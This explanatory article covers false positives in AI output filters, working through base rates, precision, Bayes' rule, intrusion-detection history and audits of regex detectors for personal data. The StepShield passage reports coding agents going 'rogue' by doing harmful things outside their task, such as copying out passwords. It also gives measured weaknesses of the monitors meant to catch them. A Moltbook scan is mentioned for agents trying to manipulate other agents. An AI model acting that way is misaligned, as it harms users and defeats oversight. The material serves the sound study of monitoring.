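# False positives in AI output filters: base rates, precision and structural validation

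## What does an output filter do, and how are its mistakes counted?

An output filter is software outside an AI model that inspects the model's responses and then allows, edits, blocks or logs them. Companies put output filters on chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service agents to catch content that should not leave the system, such as a customer's card number, a password or instructions for making a weapon. A flag is the filter's decision that a response contains its target. If the response does not contain the target, the flag is a false positive, which can block a user's answer or give an employee another log entry to read. Vendors usually sell output filters under the name "guardrails", a word that also covers checks on users' prompts and limits on the tools a model may call.

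### The path of one response

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support assistant about a parcel. The model writes "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111" and adds a delivery date. The application passes this text to the filter before the customer sees it. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a service that inspects the incoming prompt and the outgoing response. It then returns the response, or a cleaned version of it, with a list of which checks fired and which did not.

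Many chatbots deliver their answers a few words at a time, which makes them harder to filter because a filter won't recognize half a card number. According to *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)* by the network company Cloudflare, its gateway holds back the whole streamed response until the scan is over, so the user sees nothing until the model has finished.

The scan produces a match or a score, and a rule turns that into an action. For personally identifiable information (PII), AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes three actions. The filter can block the response and show a preset message, mask the item with a tag such as {EMAIL}, or report the detection and change nothing. Google has a similar log-only mode and advises customers to start with it, so that they learn how often the filter would block responses before they let it block any. The choice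 of action affects how much harm a wrong flag does. In log-only mode, the shop's misread order number only adds a line to a log. Masking would hide the order number from the customer, and blocking would hide the delivery date as well.

A company can also send flagged responses to a human reviewer. Corporate security teams have long handled alarms from intrusion detectors this way, and Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners about it for *99% False Positives*. Review can still fail, as it did in the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target, which the paper describes. A newly installed tool detected the attackers' malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which ignored it.

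### Patterns and classifiers

A pattern filter matches the form of text. It usually relies on word lists or on regular expressions, a compact notation for describing strings. A simple expression for a 16-digit card number is:

`\b(?:\d{4}[ -]?){3}\d{4}\b`

`\d{4}` means four digits, and `[ -]?` allows a space or hyphen after them. `{3}` repeats that group three times, and four more digits follow. The `\b` at either end stops the match from starting or ending inside a longer run of digits. The expression matches a card number in any of the usual spacings. It also matches the shop's order number, because nothing in it is specific to cards. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) uses the same order-number sentence in its labelling guide as an example of text that fits the card format but should not get the card label.

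Word patterns have the same problem. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed an analyst whose customer sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table". Every sale set off an alarm for SQL injection, an attack on databases, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data.

A classifier is a trained model that gives text a score for belonging to a category. Hsu and Berlin at Cisco built a small one for 12 kinds of identifier, such as card numbers. It processes the text once, and two parts use the result. The first part scores whether each kind of identifier appears anywhere in the input. The second scores every token (a word or piece of a word) and joins neighbouring high-scoring tokens into a span. The system keeps a span only when the first part has also flagged that kind of identifier.

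Someone has to choose the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags text. Google Cloud offers customers three settings, including "High", which flags only near-certain violations, and "Low and above", which flags anything with a slight indication of one. Google advises against the low setting for general categories such as hate speech because it would block harmless text.

Classifiers can use the words around a number, which the expression above cannot, but they take longer. Brown, in *LLM guardrails*, puts a regular expression at under a millisecond, a classifier at tens of milliseconds and a language model acting as judge at hundreds. Products therefore tend to mix methods. AWS, for example, combines a trained detector with regular expressions that its customers write. A classifier can also only use the text it receives, and Google's service treats each prompt and each response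 as a separate item, without the rest of the conversation. If a user asks "what's my order number?" and the model replies with 16 bare digits, the words that identify the digits as an order number are in a different item.

### The older practice: data loss prevention

Pattern filters for personal data come from data loss prevention (DLP), software that scans an organisation's files, mail and traffic for sensitive data leaving it. According to Liu and Kuhn's *Data Loss Prevention* (2010), a typical enterprise handled millions of emails and thousands of file transfers a day, and a leak could bring lawsuits or a regulatory crackdown.

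The basic technique was already standard by then. Securosis' *Understanding and Selecting a DLP Solution* (2007), a guide from a security research firm, sorted the products' methods into seven and listed rules and regular expressions first, as the most common. Its leading example was the 16-digit card number. It described the method as "prone to high false positive rates", even though vendors were already adding checksum tests and rules about nearby names and addresses. Matching text against a company's own customer database produced false positives "close to 0" in Securosis' judgement, because it looks for particular numbers instead of any number in the same format. Few companies seem to have used that method. Securosis' *The Dirty Little Secret Of DLP* estimated that "probably 80-90%" of deployments relied mostly or totally on regular expressions. This was an analyst's guess with no survey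 behind it, though the analyst followed the market closely.

AI filters reuse this machinery. Cloudflare scans model responses with the same detection engine and profiles it uses for a company's other traffic, so a change to a profile affects both. Google's service accepts templates that customers wrote for its general data scanner. A pattern that produces false positives on spreadsheets will probably produce them on chatbot answers too.

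### The confusion table

To count a filter's mistakes, somebody has to compare its flags with the truth. Take 10,000 responses from the shop's assistant, of which 100 really contain a card number. The figures are invented, and the layout is what statisticians call a confusion table:

| | Contains a card number | Contains none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,690 | 9,700 |
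| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

All the basic measures are ratios of cells in this table:

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all responses that contain a card number | 100 / 10,000 | 1% |
| Recall | Share of responses with a card number that the filter flags | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| Precision | Share of flagged responses that contain a card number | 90 / 300 | 30% |
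| False positive rate | Share of harmless responses that the filter flags | 210 / 9,900 | 2.1% |
| Flag rate | Share of all responses that the filter flags | 300 / 10,000 | 3% |

Two identities tie them together:

flag rate = recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

precision = recall × base rate / flag rate

With the shop's numbers, the second formula gives a precision of 0.90 × 0.01 / 0.03 = 0.30. A company can read the flag rate from its logs. To measure precision, somebody has to check the 300 flagged responses, and to measure recall, somebody has to find the 10 missed responses among the 9,700 unflagged ones, which nobody had a reason to read.

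Plain accuracy is missing from the list because it is close to useless here. The filter classifies 9,780 of the 10,000 responses correctly, or 97.8%. A filter that never flagged anything would be correct on 99% of them.

The false positive rate causes the most confusion. In statistics it means the share of harmless items that are flagged, as above. In everyday security talk it often means the share of flags that are wrong, which statisticians call the false discovery rate and which equals one minus precision. For the shop's filter the first is 2.1% and the second is 70%, so a vendor and a customer could both honestly quote "the false positive rate" and mean very different things.

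Several sources use these terms loosely. The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper comes from an analyst who estimated that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives, and the paper later calls this a "99% FP rate". That figure is a share of alarms, and the share of harmless events that raised an alarm could have been tiny. Brown recommends measuring the false positive rate by having people review a sample of detections, but such a sample contains no unflagged responses, so the result is again one minus precision. Expel's *How do you reduce false positives in SOC operations?* uses "true positive rate", normally another name for recall, to mean the share of alerts that turn out to be genuine. (An SOC is a security operations centre.) A reader needs to know the denominator to interpret any of these figures.

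### What counts as a mistake

People often disagree about which responses contain the target, although the table's columns assume they agree. Many of the "false positives" in the interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues were what one analyst called benign triggers, where the rule matched what its writer intended but the circumstances were legitimate. A typical case was an alarm about an outdated version of Java that the company knew about and kept anyway. The same problem arises with output filters when a chatbot gives out a firm's published phone number. Hsu and Berlin's detector flags such numbers on purpose and leaves the application to decide whether they matter. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a rival detector, looks only for private numbers, so flagging a published one would be a false positive under its definition but correct under Hsu and Berlin's.

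The choice of labels can greatly change a detector's measured recall. Hsu and Berlin scored the same output from their detector on one test collection against their own labels and against the collection's original labels. Recall for Social Security numbers was 92% with their labels and 24% with the original ones. Hsu and Berlin labeled a number only if the text gave some evidence of what it was. The original labels often include numbers without such evidence, such as the one in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which is labeled as a passport number.

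How an error is counted also depends on the category being measured. In one of their German examples, the writer asks for a 16-digit number to pay diploma fees, and a competing detector labels the card number as a tax number. That error is a miss in the table for cards and a false positive in the table for tax numbers, but it would count as a success in a table for personal data as a whole.

### The unit of counting

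The figures in the shop's table are based on responses. Counting strings, conversations or users instead would have changed every figure. Suppose the filter flags two responses in one morning. One lists 19 order numbers that each match the pattern, and the other contains a single real card number. Precision is 1 in 20 (5%) when counted by string and 1 in 2 (50%) when counted by response. If both responses belong to the same conversation, precision by conversation is 100%, because the only flagged conversation contains a real card number.

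Base rates also depend on whether messages or users are counted. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of users active in a given week. The rate is higher for users because one such message is enough to count a user who may have sent hundreds of others.

Hsu and Berlin count false positives by conversation. A conversation is a false positive for a category if the detector flags that category but it appears nowhere in the text. A conversation with one real phone number and a dozen order numbers misread as phone numbers is therefore not a false positive for phone numbers. They set their thresholds on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT, and allowed each category a false positive rate of at most 0.1%.

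They also tried treating every flag as wrong and capping the flag rate instead, which avoids the need for labelling. This failed at a cap of 0.1%, because 0.41% of those conversations, about 410, actually contain phone numbers. A limit of 100 flags would keep recall below 25% even if every flag were correct.

### The model upstream

The base rate is measured on the text that reaches the filter, so it depends on the model that wrote that text. OpenAI estimated that an update to its default model cut the responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. The update didn't change how many users arrive in distress, but a filter behind the new model would have only 20% to 35% as many bad responses to find.

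The same would happen at the shop. If a better-trained assistant wrote card numbers in 30 responses instead of 100, the unchanged filter would catch 27 of them and still wrongly flag about 210 harmless responses, so its precision would fall from 30% to about 11%. A worse model would raise the filter's precision. This is one reason to follow Brown's advice and break the logs down by model version. A sudden jump in violations after a release usually comes from a change in the prompt or the model, rarely from an attack.

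## Why are most flags wrong when the target is rare?

When card numbers became rarer at the shop, the filter's precision fell even though the filter hadn't changed. Harmless responses far outnumber those containing card numbers, so a filter that catches nearly every card number and wrongly flags only a small share of harmless responses can still produce more false flags than correct ones.

### Precision from three rates

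Call the base rate b, the recall r and the false positive rate f. The two identities that went with the shop's table then combine into one formula, in which r × b stands for the correct flags and f × (1 − b) for the wrong ones:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Bayes' rule converts the chance of a flag given a card number, which a test on labelled examples can measure, into the chance of a card number given a flag, which a reviewer wants to know. People often treat the two as roughly equal and ignore the base rate, which is how common card numbers are in the output. Statisticians call this mistake the base-rate fallacy.

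Take an AI service that produces a million responses a day, of which 1 in 10,000 contains a real card number. That makes 100 responses with a card number and 999,900 without. The filter's recall is 95%, so it flags 95 of the 100. The number of wrong flags depends on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Correct flags per day | Wrong flags per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
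| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

In the first row, the filter correctly passes 99% of harmless responses, but more than 99 of every 100 flags are wrong. Even in the last row, about half of the flags are wrong.

If the company wants 90% precision, the filter can raise at most one wrong flag for every nine correct ones, or 95 / 9 = 10.6 wrong flags a day. With 999,900 harmless responses a day, that is a false positive rate of about 0.001%, or 1 in 95,000.

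Better recall would barely raise precision. If the filter in the middle row caught all 100 card numbers instead of 95, precision would rise from 8.7% to 9.1%. Only 5 of the 998,905 responses that this filter lets through contain a card number, or about 1 in 200,000.

### How rare are real targets?

The 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, but measured rates are similarly low. In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) searched the WildChat collection of ChatGPT conversations for passwords, API keys (strings that give a program access to a service) and similar secrets. Of 82,843 conversations in which ChatGPT had written code, they confirmed real secrets in 111, or about 1 in 750. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because their search began with regular expressions and would have missed secrets in unusual formats. The rate also covers whole conversations, and in 84 of the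 111 the user had supplied the secret, so the rate in the model's own responses could be quite different.

WildChat held 837,989 conversations. If those without code contained no secrets, about 1 in 7,500 conversations in the whole collection would contain one. A filter with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would then have a precision of about 11% on the whole collection and 56% on the conversations with code. The company would get that improvement by running the same filter only on conversations with code.

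The numbers for self-harm are similar. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or 1 in 2,000, contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. It compared its detection problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI concluded that "to get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives". It also warned that small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported rates of events this rare.

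### The same rule in odds

Bayes' rule is easier to use in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a base rate of 1 in 10,000 means odds of 1 to 9,999. Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones gives:

(r × b) / (f × (1 − b)) = b / (1 − b) × r / f

odds after a flag = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio, r / f, is how many times more likely the filter is to flag a response with a card number than a harmless one. For the middle row of the table, it is 0.95 / 0.001 = 950. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9,999 by 950 gives odds of 0.095 to 1, which is a probability of 8.7%, as before. A flag from this filter is strong evidence, since it raises the probability of a card number almost 900-fold, but card numbers are so rare that the flagged response is still probably harmless.

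The odds form also shows how strong the evidence must be. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, rearranges it for courts that use software to predict which defendants will commit violence before trial:

required likelihood ratio = p / (1 − p) × (1 − b) / b

A filter's likelihood ratio is its true positive rate divided by its false positive rate. At a base rate of 1%, a filter needs a ratio of 99 for half of its flags to be correct, and 891 for 90% to be correct. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it needs 9,999 and about 90,000. Pollanen estimates that existing court tools reach ratios of roughly 2 to 6. At a 3% rate of violent re-arrest, they would need about 32 for half of their "high risk" labels to be correct.

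Pollanen proves that recalibrating a classifier doesn't solve this. Recalibrating means rescaling the scores so that a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance that the item is a target. If the rescaling keeps the items in the same order, the same items lie above the corresponding threshold, so the filter has the same recall and false positive rate as before. The scores would now match the actual probabilities, and a typical flag in the middle row would score about 0.09.

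New evidence does help. Suppose a second check passes real card numbers ten times as often as it passes the look-alikes that the first check flagged. Multiplying the first check's ratio of 950 by ten gives 9,500, and precision rises from 9% to 49%. This works only if the second ratio holds among items the first check has already flagged, so a second check that makes the same mistakes as the first adds little.

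Extra checks can also cause a filter to flag more genuine items. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested software that looks for invented references in scientific papers, a common error in AI-written text. GPT-5.1 working from memory flagged 84% of the false references and 41% of the genuine ones. With access to bibliographic databases, it flagged 97% and 48%. Recall improved, but the likelihood ratio was about 2.0 both times, so precision did not. The model tended to flag a reference if it was missing from a single database, which is often true of real papers. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when it is missing from several databases or its details conflict with a record.

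Their results also show that recall can mislead a buyer comparing products. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught only 48% of the false references, far fewer than GPT-5.1, but it flagged just 5% of genuine ones. If 2% of references are false, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, Gemini's precision is about 16% and GPT-5.1's is about 4%. (Both models now have successors.) A different base rate would change both precisions but not their order, because it multiplies both models' likelihood ratios by the same odds.

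### Axelsson's argument

Computer security researchers studied this problem long before it arose with chatbots. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied Bayes' rule to software that monitors a computer network for break-ins. He argued that the false alarm rate limits such a system far more than its ability to detect attacks does.

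Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen users, tens of workstations and a few servers. Its computers write a million audit records a day, each a line in a log of what a program or user did. He assumed at most two attempted intrusions a day, and took the figure of ten records per intrusion from an earlier study of the traces that attacks leave in logs. So 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion, a base rate of 1 in 50,000. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms.

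He then supposed a detector that catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only 1 harmless item in 100,000. Its precision is:

0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) = 67%

Axelsson's calculation of daily alarms counts ten records as one event, so the site has 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. The detector raises about one false alarm a day alongside two real ones. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, precision drops to 58%. If the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the officer gets 100 false alarms a day and precision is about 2%, even with perfect detection.

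One person could perhaps get through a hundred alarms a day, but Axelsson thought the officer would stop trying, because people who get a stream of false alarms learn to ignore the real ones. His evidence was indirect. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the longer journal version from 2000, cites research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, suggesting that most of them would have stopped trusting an alarm well before half its warnings were false. He knew of no such experiments in computer security.

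The journal version also compares the requirement with published tests. Several detectors had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. The best systems that matched known attack patterns came close to 1 in 100,000, but Axelsson doubted that this would hold in real use. He suspected that the main test had varied the attacks between training and evaluation but kept the harmless background traffic much the same. A detector that had only learned to ignore that background would then score better than it should.

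The mistake persisted even though the argument was well known. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) reviewed papers for common errors and surveyed the researchers who wrote them. Of the 49 who replied, 77% agreed that the base-rate fallacy occurs frequently in security papers, but only 46% thought it was easy to avoid in practice.

Most of Axelsson's reasoning carries over to AI output, since all it needs is a rare target in a large volume of harmless material. His assumptions about the site carry over less evenly:

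- **The base rate.** Axelsson called his probabilities subjective. An AI company can do better by sampling its own traffic, as OpenAI did.
- **Growth.** He expected logs to grow faster than intrusions, which would make precision worse every year. Card numbers in chatbot responses may well grow in step with traffic. Precision would then stay the same while the number of wrong flags increased.
- **The officer.** A tired reviewer matters only if somebody reads the flags. When a filter blocks or masks automatically, the customers bear the cost of its mistakes.
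- **One kind of target.** Axelsson treated every intrusion alike and said that this was a simplification. An output filter usually looks for many things at once, and their false positives add up. Hsu and Berlin's detector has 12 categories, each with a limit of 0.1%, so in the worst case it could wrongly flag about 1.2% of conversations.

### An agent monitor at two base rates

Recent work on AI monitors reports precision at a stated base rate, but the result can depend on the rate chosen. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors that look for "rogue" runs, in which a coding agent does something harmful outside its assigned task, such as copying out passwords. At a base rate of 8.1%, precision was 0.089 for a guard with 847 regular expressions and 0.60 for a language model acting as judge.

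The pattern guard flagged 86.1% of rogue runs and 77.8% of clean ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. A flag from it raises the chance that a run is rogue from 8.1% to 8.9%, so a reviewer could do nearly as well by picking runs at random. The judge was a much better detector, flagging 95.4% of rogue runs and 5.6% of clean ones, a ratio of 17.

The 8.1% is the share of rogue runs in a test collection the researchers generated. They call this rate conservative because agents fail far more often in other test suites. But those suites are full of tasks likely to make agents fail, and a company's ordinary traffic should contain far fewer rogue runs. At a base rate of 0.1%, 100,000 runs would include 100 rogue ones. The judge would flag 95 of them, along with about 5,600 of the 99,900 clean runs, so its precision would fall from 60% to about 2%.

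### When wrong flags are cheap

A filter with low precision can still be useful. In the million-response example, the filter with a 0.1% false positive rate produces 1,095 flags a day. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, checking them takes about nine hours and finds 95 of the 100 card numbers. Without the filter, a reviewer would have to read about 950,000 responses to find as many. How much precision a company needs depends on costs.

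Kim and colleagues recommend treating a flag on a reference as a prompt for human review, because an unchecked flag amounts to an accusation against a named author. A reviewer can often check a reference by looking up the paper, but judging whether a vague conversation about chemistry was dangerous is harder. The same precision could therefore be acceptable for references but far too low for chemistry conversations.

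Axelsson would object that reviewers stop paying attention long before they run out of time. That is a danger, but his 50% limit seems too strict as a general rule. The analyst quoted by Alahmadi and colleagues put the share of false alarms at 99%, and security teams keep working under such conditions, though not always well.

A company can also wait for more evidence before it acts. Acting on every alarm is expensive when hackers are rare, but ignoring alarms makes the detector pointless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses this dilemma by working out how long a security team should wait after an alarm before acting on it. In simulations, a simplified version of this rule did better than some common policies, including one that acts after a fixed number of alarms. Waiting suits abuse that continues over many messages, but it would not help with a leaked card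 number, which does its damage the first time.

### One filter, several base rates

A single precision figure can hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose the million responses come from two products. A billing assistant writes 100,000 of them, including 90 of the 100 with card numbers, and a general assistant writes the rest. Both use the filter with 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate:

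| Product | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing assistant | 85.5 | 100 | 46% |
| General assistant | 9.5 | 900 | 1% |
| Both | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |

The overall precision of 9% describes neither product. Switching the filter off for the general assistant would remove 900 wrong flags a day but let through about ten more card numbers. In practice, the billing assistant would probably have a higher false positive rate than the general assistant because it writes more order and invoice numbers, so the gap in precision would be smaller than in the table.

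Differences in base rates matter for fairness when the groups are people. Pollanen cites a proof by Chouldechova that if base rates differ between groups, an imperfect classifier, such as an output filter, cannot have the same precision, false positive rate and false negative rate for each group.

A tool can treat two groups unequally even when their base rates are equal. In Pollanen's model, two groups commit violence at the same rate, but the police watch one of them more closely. Its harmless members collect more arrests and other marks on their records, so a tool that counts such marks flags them more often. In one illustration, the tool's precision differs sixfold between the groups. Something similar could happen to users whose ordinary work resembles the target, such as a logistics firm with 16-digit parcel numbers. Such users may get most of the wrong flags even if they leak no more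 card numbers than anyone else.

### Errors that come in clusters

Real errors tend to have common causes, so the 1,000 wrong flags in the table for the million responses would probably come in clusters. The formula doesn't require errors to be independent, because it uses only averages, and average precision is the same whether the wrong flags are scattered or clustered. However, clustering changes how hard the wrong flags are to eliminate.

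Suppose 900 of the 1,000 wrong flags a day come from one message template that contains a long tracking number. If an engineer writes an exception for that template, 100 wrong flags a day remain and precision rises from 9% to 49%. If the errors were independent, the same improvement would require a filter with one-tenth the false positive rate. But a new template can undo the gain overnight, so a precision figure from last month may no longer hold.

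A single source can produce a large share of the matches on AI-written text. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) scanned posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for patterns such as keys, internal web addresses and attempts to manipulate other agents. It found 25,376 matches, almost a third of them (8,118) from one agent. Nobody checked how many of the matches were real, but a reviewer could have explained much of the total by looking into that agent.

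True positives cluster as well. The 84 WildChat conversations with user-supplied secrets contained only 34 different keys, because some users repeatedly pasted the same key and prompt. A filter that recognised only a few of those keys could still have high recall when measured by conversation.

### Error rates that move with the traffic

Recomputing precision for a new base rate, as in the StepShield example, assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same. This is the usual textbook assumption. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises treating both as stable "for all intents and purposes", though it adds that they can vary with how common a disease is.

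In a simulation in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, a test's likelihood ratios changed tenfold as the disease became rarer, even though the test's threshold stayed the same. The false positive rate fell because a healthier population contains fewer borderline cases, and recall also fell.

The 2% figure for StepShield's judge is a rough estimate, because the 5.6% false positive rate behind it comes from just 108 clean runs, of which the judge flagged six. Each clean run had the same task as a rogue one, so these runs were probably harder to recognize as clean than an agent's everyday work, and the judge might do much better on ordinary traffic. But for half its flags to be right at a base rate of 0.1%, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 1,000, nearly sixty times lower than in the test.

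Error rates can also rise on new data. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of genuine references in their main test and 76% in a set of newer papers, many of which it could not have seen in training. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested a small classifier that separates real secrets from placeholders such as "insert_your_key". On artificial test data, it mistook only 0.24% of placeholders for secrets. On 1,380 WildChat conversations that their regular expressions had picked out, it flagged 209, of which 98 contained no real secret. If the other 111 were the only conversations with real secrets, the classifier's false positive rate on this set was about 8%, some thirty times the rate on the artificial data.

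## How often do text patterns flag the wrong thing in real text?

The secret detector that Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested did far worse on WildChat than on artificial data, so results on artificial data are a poor guide to how often a filter flags the wrong thing. Measuring that requires running the patterns over real text and reading what they flag. The most detailed recent check used a training corpus, a collection of the text that language models learn from.

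### Reading 1,750 flags by hand

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) compared two sets of regular expressions on the Pile, a corpus of 383 billion tokens from 22 sources, including research papers, patents, legal documents and video subtitles. The older set came from *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a study of ten training corpora, and looked for email addresses, US phone numbers and IP addresses. Subramani and colleagues wrote the newer set and added a separate detector for phone numbers that start with the country code +1.

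They checked 1,750 flags by hand, 250 for each type in each set, with each 250 spread over five kinds of source: academic, dialogue, internet, prose and miscellaneous. They advise against giving such work to outside annotators because it would expose the personal data.

The older phone pattern had a precision of nearly zero, and the newer phone detectors averaged about 0.3. The newer detectors reject a match if another digit follows it, so they no longer cut ten digits out of a longer number. They also check that the North American numbering system allows the area code and the exchange code, which is the next three digits. Other rules cancel a match if the previous 20 characters include a word such as "patent", "tracking" or "receipt", or if the text leading up to it has hardly any letters, which usually means a dump of figures.

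Subramani and colleagues then estimated how many of the newer detectors' flags in the whole Pile were real. The last two columns follow from their totals:

| Type | Flags | Expected real | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 16,389,977 | 12,623,478 | 3,766,499 | 77% |
| IP address | 7,801,628 | 4,411,309 | 3,390,319 | 57% |
| Phone number | 1,275,862 | 278,332 | 997,530 | 22% |
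| Phone number with +1 | 172,326 | 28,987 | 143,339 | 17% |

Even with all the extra rules, nearly four in five phone number flags were wrong. The estimate of 278,332 real phone numbers is based on only 250 flags, so the true count could plausibly be anywhere from about 210,000 to 350,000.

The table's phone figures are also lower than the 0.3 from the hand check. Percentages elsewhere in the paper imply that 61 of the 250 ordinary phone flags (24%) and 81 of the 250 flags with a country code (32%) were real phone numbers. The estimates for the whole Pile are presumably lower because they give more weight to the kinds of source that produce the most flags, and a smaller share of the flags from those sources were real.

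The email detector had the best precision but also raised the most wrong flags, because the Pile contains so many strings that look like email addresses. Most of the phone detector's flags were wrong, but it rarely flagged anything. It raised about a million wrong flags in 383 billion tokens, or one per 384,000 tokens. If a chatbot's responses averaged 300 tokens and resembled the Pile, about 1 response in 1,300 would contain a string wrongly flagged as a phone number. That is a false positive rate of just under 0.1%, which many buyers would consider excellent.

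The audit measured only precision. Finding the missed numbers would have meant reading whole documents, which the researchers considered infeasible and a privacy risk. Some of their rules must lower recall. For example, "case" is a cancelling word because of court case numbers, so the detector would drop a real number after "In that case, call".

### Why phone numbers do worse than email addresses

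A pattern for phone numbers is more likely to flag the wrong thing than a pattern for email addresses. Many other strings that computers and catalogues produce are also ten digits with optional punctuation, but few strings besides email addresses have an @ sign and a domain with a dot in it.

Subramani and colleagues give the example MAXINT=2147483647. Programmers often write this number because it is the largest value a signed 32-bit integer can hold. It also has the format of a valid phone number, since 214 is a Dallas area code and 748 is a permissible exchange code, so a format rule can't reject it. The researchers instead use a list of excluded numbers, which also includes 1234567890 and the first ten digits of pi.

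The two studies and their published patterns suggest many other look-alikes:

| Text | Looks like | What it is | What stops the newer detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2147483647 | Phone number | Largest 32-bit integer | The list of excluded numbers |
| timeCreated: 1435687483 | Phone number | Time in seconds since 1970 | Area codes never start with 1 |
| ISBN 0306406152 | Phone number | Book number | The word "ISBN", and the leading 0 |
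| react@16.8.0 | Email address | Version of a software package | Nothing |
| 1.3.6.1.4.1 | IP address | Identifier used in network management | Nothing, in ordinary prose |

The timestamp comes from a settings file for the Unity game engine. *What's In My Big Data?* reports that the Pile contains a significant number of these files, so a pattern without an area-code rule could make the same mistake repeatedly. The package version counts as an email address because neither set of patterns requires the domain to end in letters, as ".com" does. The IP pattern doesn't check what comes after the fourth number, so it matches the first four parts of a longer identifier.

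Bank account numbers are harder still, since they are bare digits whose length varies by bank. Trained classifiers have trouble with them too. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested OpenAI's detector on 32 labelled text collections and scored it by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. On synthetic financial documents, the detector scored 0.66 for email addresses, 0.59 for phone numbers and 0.39 for account numbers. On customer-support text, it scored 0.86 for account numbers. Financial documents contain many other figures that could be mistaken for account numbers, whose format is no more distinctive in support messages.

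### The same pattern on different text

*What's In My Big Data?* also shows that a pattern's precision can depend heavily on the source of the text. Its researchers hand-checked up to 100 flags of each type in each corpus. Their phone pattern had a precision of 94% on RedPajama, a broad mix of text, and 92% on C4, which consists of web pages, but only 7% on LAION-2B-en, a collection of image captions. Many of those captions come from shopping sites such as eBay and Amazon, so most of the wrong flags were probably product codes. The email pattern had a precision of 99% on C4 but only 53% on The Stack, a corpus of source code.

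The 2023 study's result for phone numbers conflicts with the later audit. It put the pattern's precision on the Pile at 65%, while Subramani and colleagues found nearly zero. The 2023 study also estimated that the Pile contains 38 million phone numbers, but the newer detectors flagged fewer than 1.5 million strings in the same corpus, of which only about 300,000 were real. If the earlier estimate is right, the newer detectors miss more than 99% of real phone numbers, and if the later audit is right, nearly all of the 38 million are strings that only look like phone numbers.

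Chance can't explain a gap that large. One team sampled at random and the other across five kinds of source, but if precision is close to zero in all five, reweighting them can't raise the overall figure to 65%. The teams may have labelled the flags differently or run the patterns with different clean-up rules. Subramani and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy, so their near-zero figure for the older pattern deserves some caution. The 22% for their own phone detector doesn't depend on that figure.

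### A perfect score on synthetic résumés

In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) at the staffing company ManpowerGroup compared four ways to remove personal data from a prompt before it reaches a language model, and found no wrong redactions. The first method used only regular expressions. The second used Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector, which adds a trained model that recognises names. The other two were hybrids that used a trained model for names and regular expressions for nearly everything else.

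The researchers wrote a script that produced 100 synthetic résumés for warehouse jobs. Each résumé had nine personal values to remove and six business terms to keep, such as an employer, a city or a skill. Regular expressions removed 800 of the 900 personal values. The 100 they missed were the names of job references, which fit no pattern. The other three designs removed all 900, and all four designs kept all 600 business terms.

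Zero errors in 600 doesn't mean that the error rate is zero. If a design wrongly redacts a share p of harmless terms, it gets through 600 independent terms without a mistake with probability (1 − p)^600. The highest error rate that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time is:

(1 − p)^600 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 600 = 0.5%

In the earlier example of a service with a million responses a day, a false positive rate of 0.5% would produce about 5,000 wrong flags daily and a precision of about 2%. To reach 90% precision, that service needed a false positive rate of 1 in 95,000. A test to show that a filter meets that rate would need about 285,000 harmless items with no wrong flags.

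Even the 0.5% limit is too low, because the 600 terms weren't independent. The script filled the same layout from ten first names, ten surnames, five references and three cities. A filter that doesn't flag "Memphis" in one résumé probably won't flag it in the others. If each résumé counts as one trial, the limit rises to 3 / 100, or 3%. That may still be too low, because the résumés were also similar to one another.

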